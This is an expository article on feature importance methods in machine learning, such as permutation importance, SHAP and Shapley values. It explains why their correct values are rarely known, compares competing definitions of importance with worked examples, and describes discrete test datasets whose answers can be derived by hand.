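# The ground-truth problem for feature importance methods, and datasets built with known answers

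## What feature importance scores are and why their correct values are rarely known

A feature importance score is a number that expresses how much one input variable, or feature, matters to an outcome in the world or to a model's prediction of that outcome. A model here is a function, fitted to past data, that turns feature values into a prediction. Anyone can see what each feature does in a formula with three terms, but a neural network with millions of weights or an ensemble of several hundred decision trees is too complicated to read that way. Importance scores are among the most common tools for making sense of such models. Banks use them to explain refused loans, engineers to find errors in a model, and scientists to learn which of many measurements are associated with a disease.

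*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) uses a public bike rental dataset with 731 daily records and 12 features, including temperature, season, humidity, wind speed and day of the week. A random forest (a large set of decision trees whose predictions are averaged) was trained to predict the number of rentals per day, and it accounted for about 90% of the variation in the test data. Global importance is how much a feature, such as temperature, matters across all 731 days, while local importance is how much it matters to one prediction. Suppose the forest predicts 2,000 rentals for a wet Tuesday in March, and the daily average is 4,500. A local method divides the shortfall of 2,500 among the rain, the cold, the weekday and the other features. A feature with almost no global importance can still account for most of the shortfall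 on a rare day.

Ewald and colleagues applied two standard global methods to the same forest. Both methods placed several of the same features in the top six but ranked them in different orders, although neither calculation contained a mistake.

### How the main methods arrive at a score

Permutation importance, which *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) traces to Leo Breiman's work of 2001, shuffles one column of the data, so that every day receives some other day's temperature, and measures how far the model's error rises:

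$$\mathrm{PFI}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(\tilde{X}_j, X_{-j}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(X))\big]$$

Here $L$ is the error measure, $Y$ the true outcome, $\tilde{X}_j$ the shuffled feature and $X_{-j}$ all the other features. Shuffling temperature breaks its link to rentals but also its link to season, so the model predicts rentals for January days with July temperatures.

Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) deletes a feature's column, trains a new model on the remaining features and compares its error with the original model's. If season and month together carry nearly the same information as temperature, the new model does almost as well as the original, and temperature gets a low score even if the original model depended on it heavily. Permutation importance would give temperature a high score in that case, which is one reason the two methods can rank features differently.

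Impurity importance applies only to decision trees. Each split in a tree sorts the records into more uniform groups, and the method adds up the improvement from all the splits on a given feature. Training already computes these improvements, so the scores take little extra computation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a taxonomy of methods that divide a prediction among its features, points out that the naive version lacks consistency, meaning a feature's contribution to the model can grow while its score falls.

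Gradient methods measure how fast a model's output changes as one input changes slightly, so they need a model with a smooth output, usually a neural network. The slope can be a misleading measure of importance, as in an example from Sarpong and Commey. The function $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to about 0.993 at $x = 1$, so the feature accounts for the entire output, yet the slope at $x = 1$ is only 0.034. Integrated Gradients, a later refinement, averages the slope along the path from a reference input to the actual one and recovers 0.993.

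LIME fits a simple linear model to the complicated model's outputs near one input and uses the coefficients as scores. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which also explains single predictions. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory, to divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features. Averaging the size of the local scores over many predictions gives a global score for each feature.

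### The Shapley value on a small example

Lloyd Shapley proposed his rule in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a cooperative game among the players. To use it for features, one first needs a value function $v(S)$, a number for how much the set of features $S$, taken together, tells about the outcome. With $d$ features in the set $N$, the Shapley value of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

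The bracketed term is the value that $j$ adds to the set $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $j$. The Shapley value is therefore the value a feature adds, averaged over all orders in which features can be added.

Suppose there are two features, temperature and season, and $v$ is the share of the variation in daily rentals that the known features explain. In made-up numbers, $v$ is 0 when neither feature is known, 0.50 with temperature alone, 0.40 with season alone, and 0.60 with both. The features can be added in two orders, temperature first or season first.

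| Order | Temperature adds | Season adds |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature first, then season | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Season first, then temperature | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The scores sum to 0.60, the value of both features together. The values of the two features alone sum to 0.90, which is 0.30 higher because it double-counts the information they share. The Shapley value splits this overlap equally between them. That is reasonable, but other definitions of importance treat shared information differently.

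Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions: the scores sum to the total, interchangeable features get equal scores, a feature that never adds anything gets zero, and the scores for a combination of games are the same combination of the separate scores. The proof takes $v$ as given. Lundberg and Lee use the model's expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known, $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. SAGE, a global relative of SHAP, uses the drop in the model's error. *The Berkelmans-Pries Feature Importance Method* (Pries, Berkelmans and colleagues, 2023) leaves the model out and uses a measure of how strongly the outcome depends on $S$ in the data. All three methods use the same formula, but their scores differ because they define $v$ differently.

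### Why nobody can look up the correct score

An operator can check a forecast of Friday's rentals on Saturday by counting them, but cannot count how many were due to the temperature. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) makes the same distinction between prediction tasks, which have right answers to compare with, and explanations, which do not. An importance score has to be calculated, and the calculation requires choices that the data do not determine.

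Sarpong and Commey give a small example of this. A model multiplies two inputs, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, and predicts 1 for the input (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference input, Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½. With (1, 0) as the reference, it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1, because only the second has changed. Both sets of scores are correct for their reference inputs, although the model and the prediction are the same. The discrepancies look worse on real data. Pries and colleagues cite a variable that scored 3.19 on one measure and 0.265 on another. The two scores may be on different scales, so a reader cannot tell from them whether the variable matters a lot or a little.

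Even if everyone agreed on one definition, such as Lundberg and Lee's, we still could not obtain the correct values for the bike data. The formula requires $v(S)$ for every subset of the features: 4,096 subsets for 12 features and more than a million for 20. Sarpong and Commey regard exact evaluation as generally infeasible beyond about 20 features.

The number of subsets is arguably the smaller difficulty, since an algorithm called TreeSHAP computes the sum quickly for tree ensembles. The expectation inside $v(S)$ is harder. It requires the average prediction over all days with, for instance, a temperature of exactly 4 degrees, 80% humidity and a Tuesday date, including days that the process behind the data could produce but that were never recorded. The 731 records may contain no such day, so the distribution of the missing features given the known ones has to be estimated for each subset.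 Lundberg and Lee's shortcut is to treat the features as independent and fill in the missing ones with values from the whole dataset. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes that this routinely gives the model combinations that never occur, while the more careful approach of using conditional distributions is subject to errors in estimating them. The shortcut also changes the target quantity (the exactly defined number that a method is supposed to estimate), because the two versions of $v$ are guaranteed to agree only if the features are independent. SAGE has the same problem at the level of the dataset. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) describes exact conditional sampling as intractable and proves that the estimation errors for the separate subsets all enter the final SAGE score.

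*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) separates two kinds of ground truth, meaning correct importance scores known independently of the method being tested. Data ground truth concerns what matters in the process that produced the data, and model ground truth concerns what the trained model relies on, whether or not that is sensible. Nobody has data ground truth for bike rentals, because nobody wrote the rule by which people decide to cycle. Model ground truth is missing too, even though every parameter of the model is available. According to *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, this is because it would require knowledge of the model's internal reasoning, which is what people want explanations to provide.

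A model's reasoning can also contain things that nobody would think to look for. Ewald and colleagues generated data in which two features, one a nearly exact copy of the other, had no connection with the outcome. They fitted a linear model with interactions, and it predicted almost perfectly ($R^2$ of 0.9966). The model included the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$, whose two halves cancel on normal data, so the term can't be detected from the predictions. Permutation importance breaks the pairing between the copies and therefore scores both features as important. That result is false about the data but defensible as a description of the model. The researchers could tell the two readings apart only because they knew the rule behind the data, which is not known for the bike data.

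### What researchers use instead

One common substitute for ground truth is to remove features in order of their scores, highest first, and measure how the model's output changes. If the scores are good, the output should change sharply after the first few removals. This test takes little effort and needs no outside information, but the tester must choose what replaces each removed feature, such as a black patch, a blurred patch or an average value. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) tested this choice for images and found that it strongly affects which attribution method performs best.

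The output can also respond for the wrong reasons. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) studied the reverse procedure, insertion. The tester keeps the top-ranked pixels, replaces the rest and checks for high confidence in the prediction. After direct optimization for this test, scores stayed high even when the experimenters disabled the internal features that had supported the original prediction, and black images with no content could produce high confidence. Redundancy is a simpler problem. In the two-feature game above, deleting season from the full set lowers the value by 0.10, well below season's Shapley value of 0.25, and if a dataset holds an exact copy of a feature, deleting the original may not lower the value at all. A deletion test in effect applies one definition of importance, so it penalizes methods that use another.

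Some of these problems disappear if the tester retrains the model after each deletion, as in remove-and-retrain (ROAR), but the result then describes the new models rather than the one being explained. The test may also fail to separate methods clearly. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, used it to compare five methods on two real tables, one on incomes and one on credit card defaults. The summary score (the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better) ranged only from 0.394 to 0.401 on the first and from 0.374 to 0.383 on the second. The same methods differed much more on artificial data with known local scores. In a task built on interactions between features, the average rank correlation with the true scores ranged from 0.23 for LIME to 0.53 for Katakam's own method. That method had the best rank correlation on all three artificial tasks but came last on the income data. Katakam's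 explanation is that the retraining test measures global rankings, while the method is designed to produce local scores. This is plausible but can't be checked on the income data, because the true local scores are unknown.

Human judgment is another substitute. Annotators mark the part of an image or the words in a text that justify the label, and the tester measures how far the high scores overlap with the marks. The review by Dembinsky and colleagues, in its online edition at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), classes this as a measure of plausibility, meaning whether an explanation matches what people expect. If a model recognizes ships by the water around them, a correct explanation highlights the water and fails the test, because the annotators marked the ship. A method that always points to the middle of the picture may pass, because photographers tend to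 put the subject there. When an explanation looks odd, the viewer also cannot tell whether the explanation or the model is wrong. Penalizing odd explanations does harm when the model is flawed, because those are the explanations an auditor hopes to find.

The remaining option is to check whether several methods agree, but they often rank different features as most important. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Twenty-four thought that raw scores from different methods were not comparable, so they compared the top features, their order and the signs of their scores. In a separate survey by the same researchers, 86% of the answers on how to resolve a disagreement amounted to either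 a rule of thumb, such as using a favorite method, or not knowing. In the credit-risk study *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten top features, but LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owns a home outright, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

Agreement between methods would be weak evidence that their scores are correct, because some methods, including those Sarpong and Commey list, coincide for purely algebraic reasons. On certain neural networks without bias terms, for example, a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation (which passes the prediction backward through the layers) reduces to multiplying each input by its gradient, so the two methods agree on every prediction whether or not their scores are correct. Katakam calls grading methods by their agreement circular, since it rewards them for resembling each other, and *Order in the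 Court* (2021) had already advised against it after finding low agreement overall. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared several methods with the measured effect of intervening on features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from a neural network, and agreement among the methods did not track agreement with the causal effects. Most of the associations in that study were not statistically significant after correction, so it fails to find a link but does not rule one out.

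A few checks can be run without knowing the correct scores because they detect only outright failure. For example, replacing a model's weights with random numbers should change the explanation, but explanations from a technique called guided backpropagation barely change. Such a check can rule out a method, but passing it doesn't show that any particular score is right.

As a result, there are a very large number of tests and no standard. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that introduced an evaluation metric or a variant of one, and merged the more than 400 metrics in them into 41 groups. Few of the metrics came with a threshold for what counts as a good explanation. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues compare the situation to judging a clustering of data when no true clusters are known. Without an external reference, the evaluator can examine only the internal properties of the result.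 Sarpong and Commey ask authors to report the assumptions behind their scores, and supply a ten-item checklist for doing so, but do not try to name a best method. The checklist would make disagreements easier to trace but would not show whether a method computes its target quantity correctly.

Only two of the 41 groups start from a known answer. One applies explanation methods to models simple enough to read directly. The other compares scores with a ground truth that comes with the dataset, and it is the largest group, with 119 publications. More than half of those rely on human annotation, so the count somewhat overstates the field's use of known answers. The rest use constructed datasets, which researchers generate by a known rule. Because the distribution is then known, the expectations that nobody can compute for the bike data become sums that a person can work out by hand after choosing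 a definition of importance.

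## Different definitions of importance and the different answers they give

Someone who writes the rule behind a dataset knows exactly how the outcome arises, but the rule alone does not determine how important each feature is. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, quote Hama, Mase and Owen as saying that "there is no ground truth for variable importance", only several definitions that involve tradeoffs. No score is correct under every definition, but methods can still be tested against known answers. Once a researcher has chosen a target quantity, its value can be calculated from the rule, and a method can be right or wrong about it. The choice matters because the same feature in the same dataset can have zero importance under one reasonable definition and the highest importance under another.

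### Four definitions based on explained variance

Four common definitions start from the same value function. Let $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S]$ be the best prediction of the outcome $Y$ from the features in $S$, that is, the average outcome among all cases with the same values of those features. The value of $S$ is the variance of these predictions:

$$v(S) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S]\big)$$

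If the average outcome doesn't depend on the features in $S$, every prediction equals the overall mean and $v(S)$ is 0. If the features determine the outcome completely, $v(S)$ equals the variance of $Y$. $v(S)$ is also the reduction in mean squared error from using the best prediction based on $S$ instead of the overall mean.

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, define the following four quantities. Here $N$ is the set of all features, $X_{-j}$ is all features except $j$, and $f^*(X) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$ is the best prediction of $Y$ from all features.

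| Importance of feature $j$ | Formula | Practical question |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | 1 if no function of $X_{-j}$ equals $f^*(X)$ with probability 1, otherwise 0 | Does the best prediction need this feature at all? |
| Marginal | $v(\{j\})$ | How well does this feature predict the outcome on its own? |
| Conditional | $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{j\})$ | How much does this feature add once all the others are known? |
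| Shapley | the average gain in $v$ over all orders of adding features | How should features that share information divide the credit? |

A clinic that wants to replace an expensive scan with a cheap blood test needs to know the blood test's marginal importance. If the clinic will keep the scan and is deciding whether to pay for the blood test as well, it needs the conditional importance, which may be close to zero for the same test. Shapley importance is suitable when an analyst has to divide credit among overlapping measurements, such as three questionnaires that all measure anxiety.

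Structural importance considers only combinations of feature values that can actually occur. With $v$ defined as above, it is the yes-or-no version of conditional importance, because omitting a feature leaves $v$ unchanged exactly when the other features can reproduce $f^*$.

### A rule with two real features and a proxy

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen use a small example in which all four definitions disagree. Let $Z$, $W$ and $U$ be independent standard normal variables (mean 0, variance 1), and let

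$$Q = \rho Z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,U, \qquad Y = ZW + \text{noise},$$

where the noise has mean zero and is independent of everything else. The dataset contains $Z$, $W$ and $Q$ but not $U$. $Q$ is a proxy: it has no place in the rule for $Y$, but its correlation with $Z$ is $\rho$, which lies strictly between −1 and 1.

The values of $v$ follow from the best prediction each set of features allows. If we know only that $Z = 2$, the outcome is $2W$ plus noise, and since $W$ averages zero, the best prediction is still 0. The same goes for $W$ alone and $Q$ alone, so all three features have a marginal importance of 0. $Z$ and $Q$ together also have a value of 0, because $W$ is still unknown. Knowing $Z$ and $W$ gives the prediction $ZW$, which has variance 1. With $W$ and $Q$, the best guess for $Z$ is $\rho Q$, so the prediction is $\rho QW$, which has variance $\rho^2$. All three features together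 have a value of 1, because $Q$ adds nothing to $Z$ and $W$.

Conditional importance compares the full feature set with the set that lacks one feature. It is $1 - 0 = 1$ for $W$, $1 - 1 = 0$ for $Q$, and $1 - \rho^2$ for $Z$, since $Q$ can partly replace $Z$.

For the Shapley values, there are six orders in which to add three features. $Z$ adds 1 in the single order where it follows $W$ and precedes $Q$, it adds $1-\rho^2$ in the two orders where it comes last, and it adds nothing in the other three. $W$ adds 1 directly after $Z$, $\rho^2$ directly after $Q$, and 1 in each of the two orders where it comes last. $Q$ adds something in only one order, where it follows $W$ and precedes $Z$, and the gain there is $\rho^2$. Hence

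$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Shapley}(Z) &= \tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{1}{3}(1-\rho^2) = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{\rho^2}{3},\\
\text{Shapley}(W) &= \tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{\rho^2}{6} + \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{\rho^2}{6},\\
\text{Shapley}(Q) &= \tfrac{\rho^2}{6}.
\end{aligned}$$

At $\rho = 0.9$, $Z$ scores 0.23, $W$ scores 0.635 and $Q$ scores 0.135, which sum to 1. The rule treats $Z$ and $W$ identically, but $W$ scores almost three times as high because $Q$ can substitute for $Z$ and nothing can substitute for $W$. $Q$ gets more than half as much as $Z$. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen regard this as correct credit for shared information, while other researchers consider it a flaw in the definition.

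### Functional and causal importance

The definitions so far describe how features and outcome vary together in a population. Functional importance instead describes whether the output of a function, usually a fitted model, changes when a feature changes. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines a feature as functionally irrelevant if some function $g$ of the other features satisfies $f(x) = g(x_{-j})$ for every possible input $x$. The paper also defines a local version, which requires this only near one input, and a pointwise version, which requires only that the slope at that input is zero. An auditor could use functional importance to find out whether changing one entry on a loan application could change a model's decision.

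Functional and structural importance can differ because a function also has outputs for inputs that never occur. Raskutti and colleagues give an example in which $X_2$ is a clone (an exact copy) of $X_1$ and $f(x_1, x_2) = \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2$. In the data, either feature alone reproduces the prediction, so both have zero structural and conditional importance. But $f(0,0) = 0$ and $f(2,0) = 1$, so the function depends on $x_1$, even though no record could contain the pair $(2, 0)$.

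Measuring functional importance requires choosing how to vary the inputs. Shuffling a column, as permutation importance does, raises the mean squared error of the ideal function $ZW$ by 2 for $Z$, by 2 for $W$ and by 0 for $Q$. Another option is the interventional Shapley value, which uses Lundberg and Lee's shortcut of treating the features as independent. With $W$ and $Q$ known and $Z$ drawn afresh, the average prediction is 0, so $Q$ never helps, and the scores become ½, ½ and 0. According to Sarpong and Commey, the interventional version measures how the prediction changes when someone forces a feature to a given value, whereas the conditional version measures how the expected prediction changes when someone observes that value. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) also treats the two as different targets, neither preferable in every case.

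The names are easy to confuse. The "conditional" Shapley value is the Shapley importance defined above, which is different from conditional importance. The interventional version is often called the "marginal" Shapley value, but it is largely unrelated to marginal importance, which is 0 for every feature here.

| Target quantity at $\rho = 0.9$ | $Z$ | $W$ | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 1 | 1 | 0 |
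| Marginal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.19 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley | 0.23 | 0.635 | 0.135 |
| Interventional Shapley, ideal function | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Permutation, ideal function | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Every row gives exact importance values for the same rule. A method that returns 0.5, 0.5 and 0 is correct if its target is the interventional Shapley value, but wrong about all three features if its target is the conditional Shapley value.

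Causal importance asks whether intervening on a feature would change the outcome. Verdinelli and Wasserman's illustration is how the outcome would have changed if Mary had been five years younger. Raskutti and colleagues define it as the largest difference that setting the feature by hand can make to the distribution of the outcome:

$$R_j^{\text{causal}} = \sup_{x,\,x'} D\big(P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X_j = x)),\; P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X_j = x'))\big)$$

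Here $D$ is any measure of distance between two distributions that is zero only if they are equal, and "do" marks a value that someone imposes rather than observes. If the equations for $Q$ and $Y$ describe causes, then setting $Q$ does not affect $Y$. Setting $Z$ changes the spread of $Y$ but not its average, because the average of $ZW$ is zero whatever value $Z$ takes. Under a definition of causal importance based on averages, $Z$ would therefore be irrelevant when someone intervenes on it alone.

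### When the definitions agree

Marginal, conditional and Shapley importance are equal if the features are independent and the rule is additive, with $Y = g_1(X_1) + \dots + g_d(X_d)$ plus noise. Adding feature $j$ to any set of other features then increases the explained variance by $\mathrm{Var}(g_j(X_j))$, so the order in which features are added doesn't matter. In a linear rule with coefficients $\beta_j$, all three importances equal $\beta_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j)$.

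Neither condition can be dropped. When $\rho = 0$ in the example above, $Z$ and $W$ are independent and $Q$ is pure noise, but because the rule is a product, $Z$ still has a marginal importance of 0, a Shapley importance of ½ and a conditional importance of 1. Verdinelli and Wasserman show the effect of dependence in an additive rule, where $Y = \beta X_1$ plus noise, $X_1$ has variance 1 and the dataset holds $d$ identical copies of it. The conditional importance of $X_1$ is 0 and its Shapley importance is $\beta^2/d$, while its marginal importance is still $\beta^2$. With $\beta = 1$ and ten copies, these values are 0, 0.1 and 1. When the dependence is imperfect, the conditional importance in a linear rule is $\beta_j^2$ times the part of the feature's variance that cannot be predicted from the other features. A standardized feature that has a correlation of 0.9 with one other feature,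 and is independent of the rest, has a conditional importance of only $0.19\beta_j^2$.

Two definitions may assign different sizes and still agree on which features have zero importance. Raskutti and colleagues' framework deals with this weaker kind of agreement. They call a precise statement of what makes a feature irrelevant in the population a "null importance", by analogy with the null hypothesis in statistics. Besides the functional and causal versions above, they consider three others. A feature is marginally null if it is statistically independent of the outcome, and conditionally null if it is independent of the outcome once all other features are known. It is risk-null if the best model in a chosen class predicts equally well without it.

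Statistical independence is a stricter standard than $v = 0$ because it covers the whole distribution of the outcome, not just its average. In the product example, $v(\{Z\})$ is 0, but $Z$ is not marginally null, since a large value of $Z$ makes extreme outcomes more likely. A dataset designer who labels a feature "irrelevant" has to say which standard applies.

Raskutti and colleagues prove conditions under which pairs of nulls coincide and give counterexamples for when they do not:

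- If a feature is independent of the other features, being conditionally null implies being marginally null, but the reverse fails. Toss two fair coins and let $Y$ be 1 if they differ. Either coin alone leaves the chance of $Y = 1$ at one half, so each is marginally null, yet the two together determine $Y$.
- Functional and conditional nulls coincide if the outcome has no noise and the other features do not already determine the feature in question, given some regularity conditions. The clone example above violates the second requirement.
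- Risk-based and conditional nulls coincide if the model class contains the true distribution and the error measure can identify it. Let $X_1$ be uniform between −1 and 1, with $X_2 = X_1^2$ and $Y = X_2$. Given $X_1$, the feature $X_2$ adds no information. But if the analyst allows only linear models, removing $X_2$ raises the best achievable squared error from 0 to about 0.089, because no straight line in $X_1$ can follow a parabola.
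- Marginal and causal nulls coincide if an experimenter assigns the feature's values at random. Without randomization they can come apart completely. In one of the paper's simulated datasets, every relevant feature is a noisy reading of a hidden variable that drives the outcome. The readings help prediction, but changing a reading would do as little as warming a thermometer to change the weather.

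The mediator chain, in which one feature affects the outcome only through another, is the case most likely to mislead a scientist. Raskutti and colleagues use the chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3 \to Y$, where each step adds independent noise. For example, $X_1$ could be a drug's dose, $X_2$ its level in the blood, $X_3$ its level in the brain, and $Y$ drowsiness. Changing the dose changes drowsiness, so $X_1$ is causally important. But once the level in the brain is known, the dose provides no further information about drowsiness, so $X_1$ is conditionally null. If $X_1$ and each noise term have variance 1, the importances are as follows.

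| | $X_1$ (dose) | $X_2$ (blood) | $X_3$ (brain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Conditional | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley | 1/3 | 5/6 | 11/6 |

Dropping features with zero conditional importance would discard the dose, the only feature the doctor controls. All three features have positive Shapley values, but the dose has the smallest, and the values do not show that the chain begins with it.

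The same distinctions appear in the debate on fair algorithms. Raskutti and colleagues show that several fairness criteria amount to requiring that a protected attribute, such as sex or ethnicity, have no importance for the model's prediction. Each criterion uses a different definition of importance, so a lender can satisfy one and violate another. Demographic parity requires the prediction to be independent of the attribute. Equalized odds requires independence among people with the same true outcome. Counterfactual fairness requires that intervening to change the attribute would not change the prediction's distribution.

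### A minimal requirement

Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, accept that importance is partly subjective but propose one requirement for every definition. The importance of a feature should be zero if and only if the feature is independent of the outcome given all the others:

$$\psi_j = 0 \iff X_j \perp Y \mid X_{-j}$$

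The requirement determines which features score zero but not how large the other scores are, so those can vary somewhat with the analyst's purpose. For example, the number of rooms and the floor area give overlapping information about a house's price. An analyst interested in each feature's unique contribution may want to lower both scores because of the overlap, while one who cares only about predictive usefulness may not.

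Conditional importance meets the requirement under the usual assumption that the noise is additive and independent of the features, but marginal importance and Shapley importance do not. In the product example, marginal importance is zero for $Z$ and $W$, which do carry unique information, and Shapley importance is positive for $Q$, which carries none. Reyero Lobo and colleagues show the same failure in a simpler setting, with two features whose correlation is 0.6 and an outcome that is $\beta$ times one of them. If both features have variance 1, the exact Shapley values are $0.82\beta^2$ for the real feature and $0.18\beta^2$ for the other. Permutation importance and the interventional version of SAGE do meet the requirement, despite their reputation for being unreliable when features are correlated. This is because Reyero Lobo and colleagues apply them to the ideal function $f^*$, which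 does not use a conditionally null feature.

The additive-noise assumption is needed because a feature can affect only the spread of the outcome and not its average. Such a feature is not conditionally null, but the best prediction does not use it, so its conditional importance is zero. Reyero Lobo and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that an analysis built on a predictive model cannot be expected to find such a feature. They also have to exclude datasets in which one feature is an exact function of the others. If two features are clones, each is conditionally null, so the requirement would give both zero importance even if together they determine the outcome. This seems a serious restriction for anyone who builds test data with clones, because the requirement then gives no usable answer.

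### Population value, fitted model and estimate

Different procedures can estimate the same target quantity. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, describe 26 methods as combinations of three choices: how to remove a feature, which behavior of the model to analyze, and how to summarize each feature's influence. Some of these choices change the target, as the conditional and interventional Shapley values show, but others don't. For squared error, Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that retraining without a feature has the same target as keeping the model and averaging its predictions over values of that feature drawn from its distribution given the other features. If one draws a single such value instead of averaging over many, the error rises by exactly twice the conditional importance. For $Z$ at $\rho = 0.9$, the rise is 0.38 instead of 0.19. Anyone checking the size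 of scores has to account for this factor of two, or a correct method will appear to be off by 100%.

Even with a fixed target and a suitable method, three different numbers can go by the name of "the importance of feature $j$". Yasenov and Adams-Cohen separate the population value $\psi_j$, which depends only on the rule and the distribution of the data, from the value $\psi_j^{\text{fit}}$ that the fitted models would give with unlimited data for evaluation, and from the estimate $\hat\psi_j$ that a researcher computes from a finite sample. The total error then splits in two:

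$$\psi_j - \hat\psi_j = \underbrace{(\psi_j - \psi_j^{\text{fit}})}_{\text{model error}} + \underbrace{(\psi_j^{\text{fit}} - \hat\psi_j)}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

Model error comes from the limits of the model type and from training on limited data. Estimation error comes from the finite evaluation sample and from numerical shortcuts, such as sampling only some of the orders in a Shapley calculation. In the product example, the best linear fit to $ZW$ is a constant, so every importance from a fitted linear regression approaches 0 as the training data grows, although the conditional importance of $W$ is 1. A larger evaluation sample would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error. If the target is the population value, the canceling terms in Ewald and colleagues' fitted model are also model error.

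For conditional importance under squared error, Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, give an exact formula for the gap. Let $f$ be the fitted model with all features and $f_{-j}$ the one without feature $j$, and let $f^*$ and $f^*_{-j}$ be the corresponding ideal predictions. Then

$$\psi_j^{\text{fit}} - \psi_j = \mathbb{E}\big[(f_{-j} - f^*_{-j})^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(f - f^*)^2\big].$$

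Two poor models can therefore give the right importance if they fall short of their ideals by the same amount. If the reduced model falls further short than the full model, the feature looks more important than it is, and if the full model falls further short, the feature looks less important than it is. For example, $Z$ at $\rho = 0.9$ has a true conditional importance of 0.19. If the full model falls short by 0.25 and the reduced model by only 0.04, the fitted importance is −0.02, and a feature that the rule depends on appears slightly harmful.

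Zhao and Williamson prove that the gap becomes negligible relative to sampling noise if both models approach their ideals faster than $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the sample size. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* argues that flexible models are unlikely to meet this condition, citing convergence slower than $n^{-1/(d+2)}$ for large neural networks with $d$ features. With 10 features and 10,000 records, and ignoring constants, the required rate gives 0.10 and the cited rate gives 0.46. The paper finds that error in importance estimates comes mainly from the model's excess risk, which is how much worse it predicts than the ideal function. It recommends averaging the predictions of several models before computing importance, because averaging their separate importance scores reduces the noise but not each model's excess risk.

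*Marginal and Conditional Importance Measures from Machine Learning Models* (2025) split the error of a permutation-based importance into components and found an extra bias term, so even a highly accurate model could give an inaccurate importance. Low prediction error means that a model predicts well on inputs that occur, but permutation importance also depends on its predictions for the combinations of feature values that shuffling creates.

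## Discrete datasets whose importances can be derived by hand

When every feature and the outcome can take only a few values, the whole distribution fits into a short table. The population value of an importance score is then a sum over the rows, which can be computed without fitting a model or approximating an integral. Pries and colleagues built 28 such datasets, with one to six features each, and published the importance of every feature to three decimals to test 468 importance methods against. They call their answers natural and defensible but concede that what counts as correct is subjective. The answers come from Shapley's formula with one particular value function.

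### A value function for outcomes that are only labels

Explained variance requires an outcome that has an average, but a diagnosis or a means of transport is only a label. Berkelmans, Bhulai and colleagues (2022), in *The BP Dependency Function*, proposed a measure that compares probabilities instead. It asks how far knowing $X$ shifts the distribution of $Y$ on average, and divides the answer by the largest shift that any feature could cause:

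$$\mathrm{UD}(X,Y)=\sum_x P(x)\sum_y \big|P(y\mid x)-P(y)\big|,\qquad \mathrm{Dep}(Y\mid X)=\frac{\mathrm{UD}(X,Y)}{\mathrm{UD}(Y,Y)}$$

As a small example, take ten made-up days at a bike rental shop.

| | Busy | Quiet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Dry | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| All days | 6 | 4 | 10 |

When the weather is unknown, the chance of a busy day is 0.6. On a wet day it falls by 0.35 to 0.25, and the chance of a quiet day rises by the same amount, so the total shift is 0.70. On a dry day the chance of a busy day rises to 0.833, and the total shift is 0.467. Four days in ten are wet, so the average shift is $0.4 \times 0.70 + 0.6 \times 0.467 = 0.56$.

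The shift is largest for someone who already knows the outcome. On a busy day, this person's probabilities move from 0.6 and 0.4 to 1 and 0, a total shift of 0.8. On a quiet day, the total is 1.2. The average is $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 1.2 = 0.96$, and the same reasoning gives $\mathrm{UD}(Y,Y)=2\big(1-\sum_y P(y)^2\big)$ for any discrete outcome. The dependency of business on weather is therefore $0.56/0.96 = 0.583$.

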